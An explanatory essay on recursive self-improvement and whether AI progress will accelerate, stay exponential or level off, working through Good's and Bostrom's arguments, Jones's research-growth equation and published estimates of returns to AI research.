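# Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion: will AI progress accelerate, stay exponential or level off near human ability?

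## The argument that AI could speed up its own development

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, whether or not people still take part. An intelligence explosion is a period of rapidly accelerating AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. A mild form of recursive self-improvement is already under way, and people disagree about whether it will grow into an explosion. Progress could accelerate, stay exponential, roughly as it has been for a decade, or level off, possibly near the ability of the best human experts.

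The idea predates any machine able to do such research. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, gave the idea the form that later writers cite.

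### Good's argument and the gap in it

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. The rest of the reasoning is short enough to number:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
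4. A better machine is also a better designer, so step 3 applies again to each successor.
5. Intelligence therefore climbs from machine to machine and leaves people far behind.

Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to produce human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that spending twice as much would produce an ultraintelligent one. On that view, whoever reaches the human level can go past it by spending more, so progress has no special reason to stop there.

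The weakness is in step 4, where "better" could mean any amount. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reconstructed the argument premise by premise and found that it depends on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is false, a 10% gain in one generation might lead to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would still design a better one, but intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting level. Chalmers noted that the thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit or because more intelligent systems are not better designers.

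Good also didn't specify how long each round of improvement would take. Chalmers quoted an early calculation by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles after two years of work by AI designers. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings happen within four years. But if every round takes two years, no matter how capable the designers become, a 10% gain per round is less than 5% a year, which is too slow to count as an explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one full round, from a system to its improved successor, the generation time.

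Neither gap refutes Good's argument. Chalmers pointed out that proportionality need not hold forever, since a hundred or so sizeable steps might be enough. The argument also works without a single quantity called "intelligence", as long as some ability can be used to improve itself. Programming is an example, because AI systems that are better at programming can write systems that are better still. Other abilities then improve only to the extent that they are correlated with programming ability. Chalmers thought this was more likely for scientific ability than for happiness. The question Good left open has to be settled by measurement, which requires some idea of what AI researchers improve when they improve an AI system.

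### How people make an AI model

A present-day AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it on enormous amounts of text and other data, repeatedly adjusting the weights so that it predicts the data better. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program checks the answers, and further training strengthens the patterns that led to correct ones. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits reinforcement learning with many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. Finally, developers add software that gives the finished model tools and instructions.

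One of several ways research advances AI is by improving the algorithms, meaning the design of the network and the training procedure. This progress is usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when reaching a given level of performance takes half as much computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates, from the computation needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2, that efficiency has grown 700-fold since that year, or about 2.5-fold a year for seven years.

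Research also improves training data, much of which companies now create. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, a forum post by invertedpassion (2026), describes how a supplier hires an expert in, say, cross-border company buyouts to build a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of these practice environments, and AI agents can help build them, for instance by interviewing the expert.

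Training compute, the chips and running time that go into the final model, depends mostly on money and the chip industry. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three trends. Computation per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency about 3-fold. Together these increase "effective compute" roughly 11-fold a year, which they round down to ten. AI research itself supplies only the growth in algorithmic efficiency. In a software intelligence explosion, progress would come from better algorithms and data alone, with a fixed stock of chips, so algorithmic efficiency would have to grow fast enough to make up for the missing growth in the other two.

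Researchers also need chips for experiments. Most ideas for better training seem reasonable but don't help, so a team tests them by training smaller models with and without the change and comparing the results. The chips used for these tests are called experiment compute, as distinct from the chips that train a final model or serve customers. An AI researcher that produced a thousand ideas a day would still have to wait for chips to test them.

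The word "self" in recursive self-improvement is slightly misleading. Ord lists half a dozen loops, most of which don't involve a program editing itself. They include AI designing better chips, making the next model's training cheaper, tuning its own weights and rewriting the software around it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that the loop can run through AI agents, people, automated graders and data centres together, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

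### Four different claims

Writers on the subject run four claims together, and often offer evidence for one as though it supported another.

The weakest claim, which nobody disputes, is that AI helps with AI research. Ord's examples go back to 2016, when researchers used AI to find better procedures for training neural networks. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code. But almost every technology helps to improve itself, as Cunningham and colleagues remark, so this feedback loop alone is very little evidence that AI progress will accelerate.

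A much stronger claim is that AI does all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues define the relevant ability as making technological improvements autonomously, at least as well as human researchers and at the same cost. A company with such a system might still employ people because of regulation or because it is slow to change. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's scale, which starts with people writing all the code, as they did before 2023. Agents now hand work to other agents, and in the last stage they design and train their own successors.

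Acceleration is self-sustaining if the growth rate of AI progress keeps rising with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. Full automation does not guarantee this, because each discovery may speed up research by less than it raises the difficulty of making the next one. Cunningham and colleagues raise this objection to Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration where the extra research productivity from an improvement outweighs the rising difficulty, and notes that this need not coincide with any given level of intelligence. Full automation is not strictly necessary either, since people could remain involved as long as progress did not depend on hiring more of them.

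The last claim is that growth will be singular, meaning that ability goes to infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. A model with a singularity must stop fitting at some earlier point. Singular growth is also a much stronger claim than acceleration. If monthly growth is 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and keeps rising by ten points every month, it is super-exponential, meaning that the percentage rate itself keeps increasing, but ability is still finite on every date.

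Researchers use "intelligence explosion" to mean different things. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses it for exponential growth in capabilities through AI building better AI. According to Hastings-Woodhouse's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (2025), a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers used it to mean technological progress becoming more than ten times faster within five years, and 53% of respondents gave that at least even odds. Someone could consistently expect that speedup without expecting growth to reach infinity in finite time.

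### Three paths

Suppose algorithmic efficiency is 1 today and doubles over the coming year. The invented numbers below show three ways it could change after that.

| Year | Steady exponential growth | Accelerating growth | Growth that flattens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 120 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 32 | 720 | 4.5 |

On the steady path, efficiency grows by 100% every year and reaches 1,024 times its starting level by year ten. On the accelerating path, the growth rate rises from 100% to 200% to 300% and so on, and by year ten efficiency has passed 39 million times its starting level, which is still finite. Singular growth would require each doubling to take half as long as the one before (a year, then six months, then three), so that efficiency became infinite at the end of year two. On the flattening path, the growth rate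 halves each year and efficiency never exceeds 4.8 times its starting level.

After one year the columns are identical. After two years the values are 4, 6 and 3, and real measurements are too rough to tell those apart with much confidence. Genewein and colleagues, for example, collect estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency that range from 3-fold to 6-fold. They expect the balance between accelerating and slowing forces to be hardest to measure early in the process. For a similar reason, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) warns against inferring sustained acceleration from gains over a few generations.

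The shape of the progress curve also depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the Elo scale used to rate players. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, as Ord explains, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The claim that AI progress is accelerating is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the measure. Algorithmic efficiency has natural units, which helps to explain why modellers like it. But efficiency is different from ability, and Cunningham and colleagues note that efficiency could accelerate while ability stayed at a hard ceiling.

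AI progress could also follow more than one of these paths over time. Genewein and colleagues expect even explosive growth in a finite world to slow eventually into an S-shaped curve. A plateau, where AI ability stops or nearly stops rising for a long time, could come after an explosion or in place of one. Much then depends on the level of ability at which the plateau occurs.

### Human level is a range

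The human range on a task runs from an ordinary adult to the best human experts, and it can be very wide. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives a rating of about 800 Elo for a beginner and 2882 for the highest-rated human on record. Taken at face value, the Elo formula implies odds of about 160,000 to 1 in favor of the stronger player. Machines entered the human range by 1957 and passed the top of it in 2006, some 49 years later. By 2020 the best program was rated 3558.

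AI progressed at different speeds on other tasks. Go programs took more than thirty years to get from beginner to superhuman, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), while image classifiers took three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one (AI Impacts, 2020). Progress on a single task can also look either slow or sudden. According to Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Go programs took twenty years to get from losing to children who played under a heavy handicap to world champion. The last part, from never having won a professional game, took only six months, so progress looks sudden to someone who equates human level with professional level.

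Definitions of human-level AI differ in how much ability they require. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses one well-educated adult as the standard and explicitly excludes the combined skill of all such adults. Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system that performs at the human median on most cognitive tasks. They reserve "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology. A system that only matched top experts in nearly every field would fall between the two, though they grant that it would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

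No AI system sits at a single point in the range of human ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes scoring each system on ten mental faculties against both the median and the best of a human sample, because a system can beat the best person on one faculty and trail the median on another. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found that the models tested were strongest in factual memory, language and social cognition, and that planning actions and object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of sight) were among their weakest areas.

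The same unevenness appears in AI research. Salvaggio describes a 2026 experiment in which agents tackled the questions behind not-yet-published machine-learning papers, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents coped with the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses and at noticing when an approach had failed and they should start over. A system like that can be far better than the best human programmer and still leave people to decide what is worth testing. Its effect on the pace of research then depends on how much those decisions slow the rest of the work.

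## The feedback loop as an equation

Suppose for now that AI can do all of the research, including the decisions about what is worth testing. Better AI then adds to the research effort, but the easiest improvements run out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put both effects into one formula in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Superintelligence 6*, the notes of a reading group on the book, it reads:

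rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, at first because success would attract money and staff. Later the system would reach a "crossover", after which most of the effort would come from the AI. In the notes, Google is an example of how far an ordinary product is from that point. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the company would save 0.05% of its working time, and its next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast.

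The formula is true by definition, so it predicts nothing until someone specifies how effort and recalcitrance change as intelligence rises. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) considers two cases in which effort rises linearly with intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises linearly, the two increases largely cancel and intelligence gains about the same amount every year. In one of Bostrom's own examples, intelligence reaches infinity after 18 months. Bostrom didn't mean this literally. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes his book's warnings that the equations are "intended for illustration only" and that the example would fail near the physical limits of information processing.

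The formula is therefore compatible with linear, exponential and singular growth. We can't determine by measurement which assumption is right because, as Benthall points out, Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance. More recent models avoid this problem by replacing intelligence with algorithmic efficiency and using an equation from economics.

### Jones's equation for research

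The economist Charles Jones devised the equation to explain economic growth. Many earlier models implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialized economies contradicts this, and proposed a model in which long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows. Its central equation is:

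dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which in the AI version is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The stepping-on-toes parameter, λ, determines how much faster research goes when labour doubles. The idea-difficulty parameter, β, determines how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

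Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6, or about 1.52, which is less than double because some of the researchers duplicate each other's work. Doubling A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71, so with the same team, growth is about 29% slower in percentage terms. Jones (2021) notes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that when β is below 1, earlier ideas still make researchers more productive in absolute terms. Researchers then add more to A each year than the same number did before, but not enough to maintain the percentage growth rate.

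A team of fixed size therefore slows down. Growth can stay exponential only if research labour keeps growing, so that the rise in L^λ makes up for the fall in A^(−β). The two balance when λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranged, that is:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. If r is 1.2 and research labour grows by 20% a year, efficiency grows by about 24% a year. Equivalently, efficiency doubles 1.2 times each time cumulative research effort doubles.

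### Replacing people with AI

Now let AI do the research. If C is the stock of chips that runs the AI researchers, the amount of labour is

L = C·A

because doubling efficiency halves the computation each researcher needs, and the same chips can then run twice as many. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

According to Ord, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff made the same substitution in 1985, in a model of AI researchers who speed up computer chips. In a software intelligence explosion the number of chips is fixed, so δC^λ is constant. Dividing by A again shows that the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each improvement therefore raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β and lowers it if λ is smaller. Since r equals λ/β, progress accelerates exactly when r is above 1.

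With the same numbers as before, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.52. It also makes the next improvement harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate by 0.71. The product is 1.07, so the growth rate rises by 7%. If β were 0.75, the second factor would be 0.59 and the growth rate would fall by 10%.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models the feedback loop by counting research papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last. Two researchers then take three months to write the next six papers, four researchers take four and a half months to write the 18 after that, and progress slows. If each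 doubling instead needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, two researchers write the next three in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. In this model efficiency would reach infinity after eight months. Both cases have diminishing returns, but progress accelerates only if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

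Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. His r and the r used here cross 1 at the same point but differ elsewhere. For example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3 give r = 2 in the notation used here and r = 1.3 in Ord's.

### How quickly growth accelerates

In this equation, an r above 1 always leads to infinity at a finite date, but the acceleration can be slow. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling takes six months.

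| β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.110 | 15.3 months | 100 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.933 | 3.2 months | 45 months |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.812 | 0.9 months | 28 months |

With r = 1.2, efficiency has to double ten times, roughly a thousandfold improvement, before its growth rate doubles. After the first year, efficiency would be 4.2 times its starting level, compared with 4 times under steady growth and 3.7 times with r = 0.8, so an explosion with r = 1.2 would be hard to identify in its first year. In the model, efficiency still becomes infinite, but only after 90 months. With r = 2, this happens after 32 months, and the tenth doubling takes about four weeks.

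The ratio r = λ/β doesn't fully determine these speeds, because the growth rate depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ were 1 and β were 0.5, r would still be 2, but ten doublings would take 20 months instead of 28, because less of the parallel work would be wasted.

The value of r also doesn't determine how long the first doubling takes. That depends largely on how many AI researchers the chips can run at the moment of full automation. With λ = 0.6, ten times as much research labour makes research about four times as fast. Progress can therefore be very fast even if it slows down from the start. Forethought considers a case where r = 0.7, no work is duplicated and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. The r = 1.2 path in the table, where the first doubling takes six months,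 needs about 26 months to improve as much. In the first year, the size of the initial jump in research speed may matter more than whether r is above or below 1.

### Why exponential growth is a special case

Growth is exactly exponential only if λ equals β. Nothing in the model makes them equal, since λ depends on how much parallel work overlaps and β on how fast good ideas run out. Economists call this a knife-edge case, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets it aside in a footnote for that reason.

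Ord objects that the knife edge comes partly from using a power of A. Suppose instead that AI researchers help each other a little, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their total number. The growth rate of A is then proportional to log(A), and progress accelerates forever without ever becoming infinite. Jones's equation with AI labour has no such middle ground between exponential and singular growth. Forethought suggests that people could also keep growth near the knife edge by restricting AI research when it seems too fast and lifting the restrictions when it seems too slow. Governments did something similar with lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

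The model makes exactly exponential growth unlikely because that requires r to equal 1, but growth could be nearly exponential over the range that people care about if r is close to 1. With λ = 0.6 and r = 1.05, the growth rate would rise by only 22% while efficiency improved a thousandfold. With r = 0.95, it would fall by 20%.

Today's roughly exponential progress doesn't imply that r is close to 1, because the inputs to research have been growing as well. Jones's equation with human labour gives exponential growth for any r, as long as the labour itself grows exponentially. For example, Jones describes how the number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year for several decades from 1971, even though the research effort needed to double it rose 18-fold.

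Suppose that algorithmic efficiency now doubles every six months. Research labour must then be doubling every 12 months if r is 2, or every 4.8 months if r is 0.8. Efficiency grows at the same rate in both cases, but once AI did the research on a fixed stock of chips, growth would accelerate with r = 2 and slow down with r = 0.8.

The useful evidence is therefore how fast efficiency has grown compared with research inputs. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a "conventional model" in which returns are high enough for an explosion if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the inputs used to improve them. Estimates of r usually start from this comparison, but every such estimate uses data from a period when chips were becoming more plentiful. Forethought warns that researchers may have been finding the easy improvements at each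 new scale of hardware. With a fixed stock of chips, there would be no new scale to try, and r could be lower than the historical data suggest.

### What the equation leaves out

Setting L = C·A treats a doubling of efficiency as a doubling of the number of identical researchers, with no researcher getting smarter. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", and thinks an actual intelligence explosion has yet to be modelled. Ord sees the equation as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably choose the best mix of efficiency and intelligence.

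Forethought tries to cover both by counting a new capability as a doubling if it increases AI's cognitive output as much as doubled efficiency would. That puts intelligence and efficiency in the same unit, but the exchange rate between them is hard to measure. Nobody knows how many average researchers can replace one exceptional researcher, and for some problems no number may be enough.

The equation gives a lower bound only if the rest of it is right, and some of its omissions make it too optimistic. Epoch AI points out that it includes cognitive labour but not experiments, which better algorithms may not make much cheaper. The equation also assumes that no research task still needs people, and that AI researchers benefit from each discovery without waiting for a new model to finish training. A should measure the efficiency of running AI researchers, but some of the available data measure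 the efficiency of training models.

Holding the number of chips fixed biases the model in the opposite direction. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to several kinds of research that improve one another, and to an economy that spends part of its extra output on more research. Growth is explosive if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if the software loop alone would not. In a simulation based on recent trends, the model reaches a singularity within six years when all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors are automated.

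The equation also sets no upper limit on efficiency. With r = 0.8, every doubling in the table takes longer than the last, but efficiency still eventually passes any given level. Ord attributes this to the power law, in which difficulty increases by the same proportion with every doubling. For AI progress to level off, β would have to rise as research advances, and r would have to fall toward zero. A measurement of r today is therefore decent evidence about the next few doublings but much weaker evidence about the fiftieth.

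## How quickly AI research runs into diminishing returns

On the steady path of Jones's equation, where extra effort just makes up for extra difficulty, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies this method to computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. From 2012 to 2022, the computation needed to train a vision program to a given standard halved about every 9 months, while the number of researchers publishing in the field doubled about every 13 months. Efficiency therefore doubled about 1.45 times for each doubling of researchers, which is the estimate of r.

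The calculation takes one line, but the answer is right only if growth was steady, the figures measure the right things and the researchers caused the improvement. Most disagreement about r comes from doubts about one of these conditions.

### Research outside AI

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with its results across a range of industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Everywhere they looked, effort had risen substantially while research productivity, the growth each researcher produces, had fallen sharply. For example, the effort needed to double chip density rose 18-fold.

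Falling productivity means that β is above zero, but r can still be above 1, and in chip research it seems to have been far above 1. Forethought cites estimates of r of about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. These are probably somewhat too high, because they include savings that came from larger factories and more experienced workers rather than from research.

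For the US economy as a whole, r is much lower. Total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.27, close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues reported. Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's equation to the same data year by year and got 0.25. But they also found that a model in which the number of researchers has no effect on productivity fits the data almost as well (p = 0.13). If that model is right, the two trends are unrelated and their ratio doesn't measure returns to research.

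### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues had their best data for Stockfish, a free chess program. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared platform, so the researchers measured research effort by the number of tests per day. They measured efficiency by converting gains in Elo rating into the equivalent gain in computing time. Between 2013 and 2024, efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, a ratio of 2.4. Fitting the full equation to 255 measurements gave an r of only 0.83.

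The two figures differ because Stockfish's efficiency was not growing at a steady long-run rate. If r is 0.83, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of about 19% a year in the long run. Growth of 55% would then have been temporary, but dividing one growth rate by the other assumes it was permanent. The fitted figure has a weakness too, because developers may run more tests when progress looks easy, in which case progress affects effort as well as effort affecting progress.

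The same researchers made rougher estimates for four other kinds of software, including linear programming, which finds the best solution under simple numerical constraints, and SAT solvers, which check whether a logical formula can be true.

| Field | Period | Measure of effort | Ratio of growth rates | Fitted r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1948–2014 | Research spending divided by wages | 0.27 | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06 |
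| Computer chess | 2013–2024 | Tests per day | 2.4 | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | Published authors | 1.51 | 1.08 | 90% interval 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | Published authors | 1.45 | 1.44 | 90% interval 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | Published authors | 1.66 | 1.58 | 90% interval 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | Published authors | 4.17 | 3.54 | 90% interval 1.28 to 6.90 |

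Each of the last four rows rests on a single observation, the average growth rate of efficiency over the whole period. Erdil and colleagues combined it with a very broad starting assumption, under which r had a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37. The observation narrowed that range a great deal, but one observation isn't enough to test whether Jones's equation fits the field. SAT solvers are the only software in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1, and the efficiency figure behind that result is especially rough. It is based on a remark in another paper that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, and on the rule of thumb that hardware doubles every two years.

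*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, condenses these results into a default of about 1.25, but researchers disagree about which fields should count most. Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess, which is just below the threshold, because chess has the best data. Forethought gives the most weight to computer vision, because the other fields either don't use large neural networks or, like reinforcement learning, have figures for how much practice a program needs instead of how much computation. Both fields provide weak evidence, since chess programs are unlike today's large AI models and the data on computer vision are poor, and it isn't obvious which evidence is weaker.

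Even within computer vision, the estimate of r depends on the measure of efficiency. Forethought also reports an OpenAI analysis that found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, compared with every 9 months in the estimate above. If the number of authors doubled every 13 months, that slower rate would reduce r from 1.45 to about 0.8.

### The case for a higher figure in AI

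In Forethought's report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that estimates like these are too low for present-day AI. They start from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and mention a preliminary Epoch AI analysis that puts r at least as high for language models. They then consider gains that measurements of training efficiency leave out. Fine-tuning a finished model, giving it better tools and making it run faster all multiply the gains from better training, which they think could raise r by up to a factor of two. Software research gives AI new abilities as well as reducing the compute needed for existing ones, and this could plausibly double r again. Their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4, "with high uncertainty".

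The direction of these adjustments is reasonable, but their size is close to guesswork. Eth and Davidson cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after training are worth a 3-fold increase in computing power each year, about the same as its 2.8-fold estimate for training algorithms. Anthropic published no reasoning for the 3-fold estimate. Eth and Davidson have no measurement for new abilities, only the observation that AI has become useful mainly by doing new things. A larger r also requires that research effort grew no faster than the number of authors suggests, but companies' spending on AI research has risen very quickly.

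Measuring the compute needed to train programs rather than to run them may matter less. OpenAI found that the compute needed to run an image-recognition program halved every 15 months, almost exactly as fast as the compute needed to train one.

### How fast efficiency is growing

The ratio is uncertain because estimates of its numerator, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, differ several-fold. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI article by Anson Ho, collects these estimates. Two studies give about 3-fold a year, another gives 6-, 10- or 20-fold depending on the method, and a fourth has a median of 16-fold. Ho's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

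Some researchers pick a level of ability and track how much less computation newer models need to reach it. They have few models to compare, so a single pair can give an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall 244 million-fold in a year. Others fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once, but this requires assumptions about how software improves. One of Ho's own papers assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill, who also works on these estimates, has argued that because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as low as a ninth of the paper's figure.

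These differences affect r, but less than they first appear to, because r is calculated from the logarithms of the growth factors. If research effort triples every year, 3-fold annual growth in efficiency gives an r of 1, and 10-fold growth gives 2.1.

Ho also doubts that better algorithms explain most of the measured gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, have fairly similar designs, yet 10-fold efficiency growth a year would make the newer model about a million times as efficient. Better training data could account for much of the difference, especially data produced by other AI models. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability with about 3% of the training compute. The 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, and the most advanced model has no better model to imitate. If the growth in efficiency includes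 gains from purchased data but the growth in effort leaves out what companies paid for that data, the estimate of r will be too high.

### Better ideas or more chips

The remaining difficulty is that almost everything in AI research has grown at once. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Suppose that efficiency has tripled every year too. The historical record would look the same whether researchers or chips produced all the gains. With a fixed stock of chips, adding millions of AI researchers would speed up progress enormously if researchers produced the gains, but would barely help if chips did.

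In the US productivity data, research effort and productivity rise almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974, so more years of data don't help much in estimating λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 66 yearly observations are only about as informative as three for this purpose. The ratio r can still be estimated, but working out how quickly growth would accelerate requires separate values of λ and β.

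In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to separate the effect of researchers from that of chips, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of an economic model, which gave different results.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives more direct evidence that chips have played a part. According to Epoch AI, Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained models at different scales with older and newer algorithms. In training runs of 10^15 operations, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM. In runs 30 times as large, it was 26 times as efficient. The same invention therefore became more valuable as companies bought more chips, without any further ideas.

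Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the change from the LSTM to a modern Transformer brought a total efficiency gain of over 20,000-fold at the scale of recent large models, about 10^23 training operations. They attribute most of it to two changes, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Epoch AI puts the yearly improvement at that scale at 2.23-fold, while Cunningham and colleagues put it at 2.5-fold, and at 1.5-fold for small models. The weak point of the Gundlach estimate is that it extrapolates from experiments that stopped at 10^18 operations, a hundred thousand times below the scale of recent large models. Those experiments also didn't test improvements in data or later training.

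If efficiency gains depend on scale, holding the number of chips fixed could stop them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which the quality of algorithms counts only up to the amount of training compute. A company with 100 units of compute benefits from better algorithms until their quality reaches 100, and further improvements don't help until it buys more chips. But they also offer a more hopeful explanation for the same findings, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because companies were paying them to train ever larger models. With a fixed number of chips, AI researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that work well without more compute, as university groups with small budgets already do.

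Ho thinks faster growth in efficiency makes a software intelligence explosion more likely, but dependence on scale makes it less likely and probably has the larger effect. Ho still gives roughly a 15% chance to something like a 100,000-fold software improvement in one year.

### Measuring the loop as it runs today

All these estimates concern what would happen if AI did all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether today's partly automated loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration. To do so, they measure how capable AI models are with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. A statistical procedure estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so only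 differences between scores are meaningful. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

Acceleration is self-sustaining in their model if:

r × (rise in research effort per point) × (points gained per unit rise in the logarithm of efficiency) > 1

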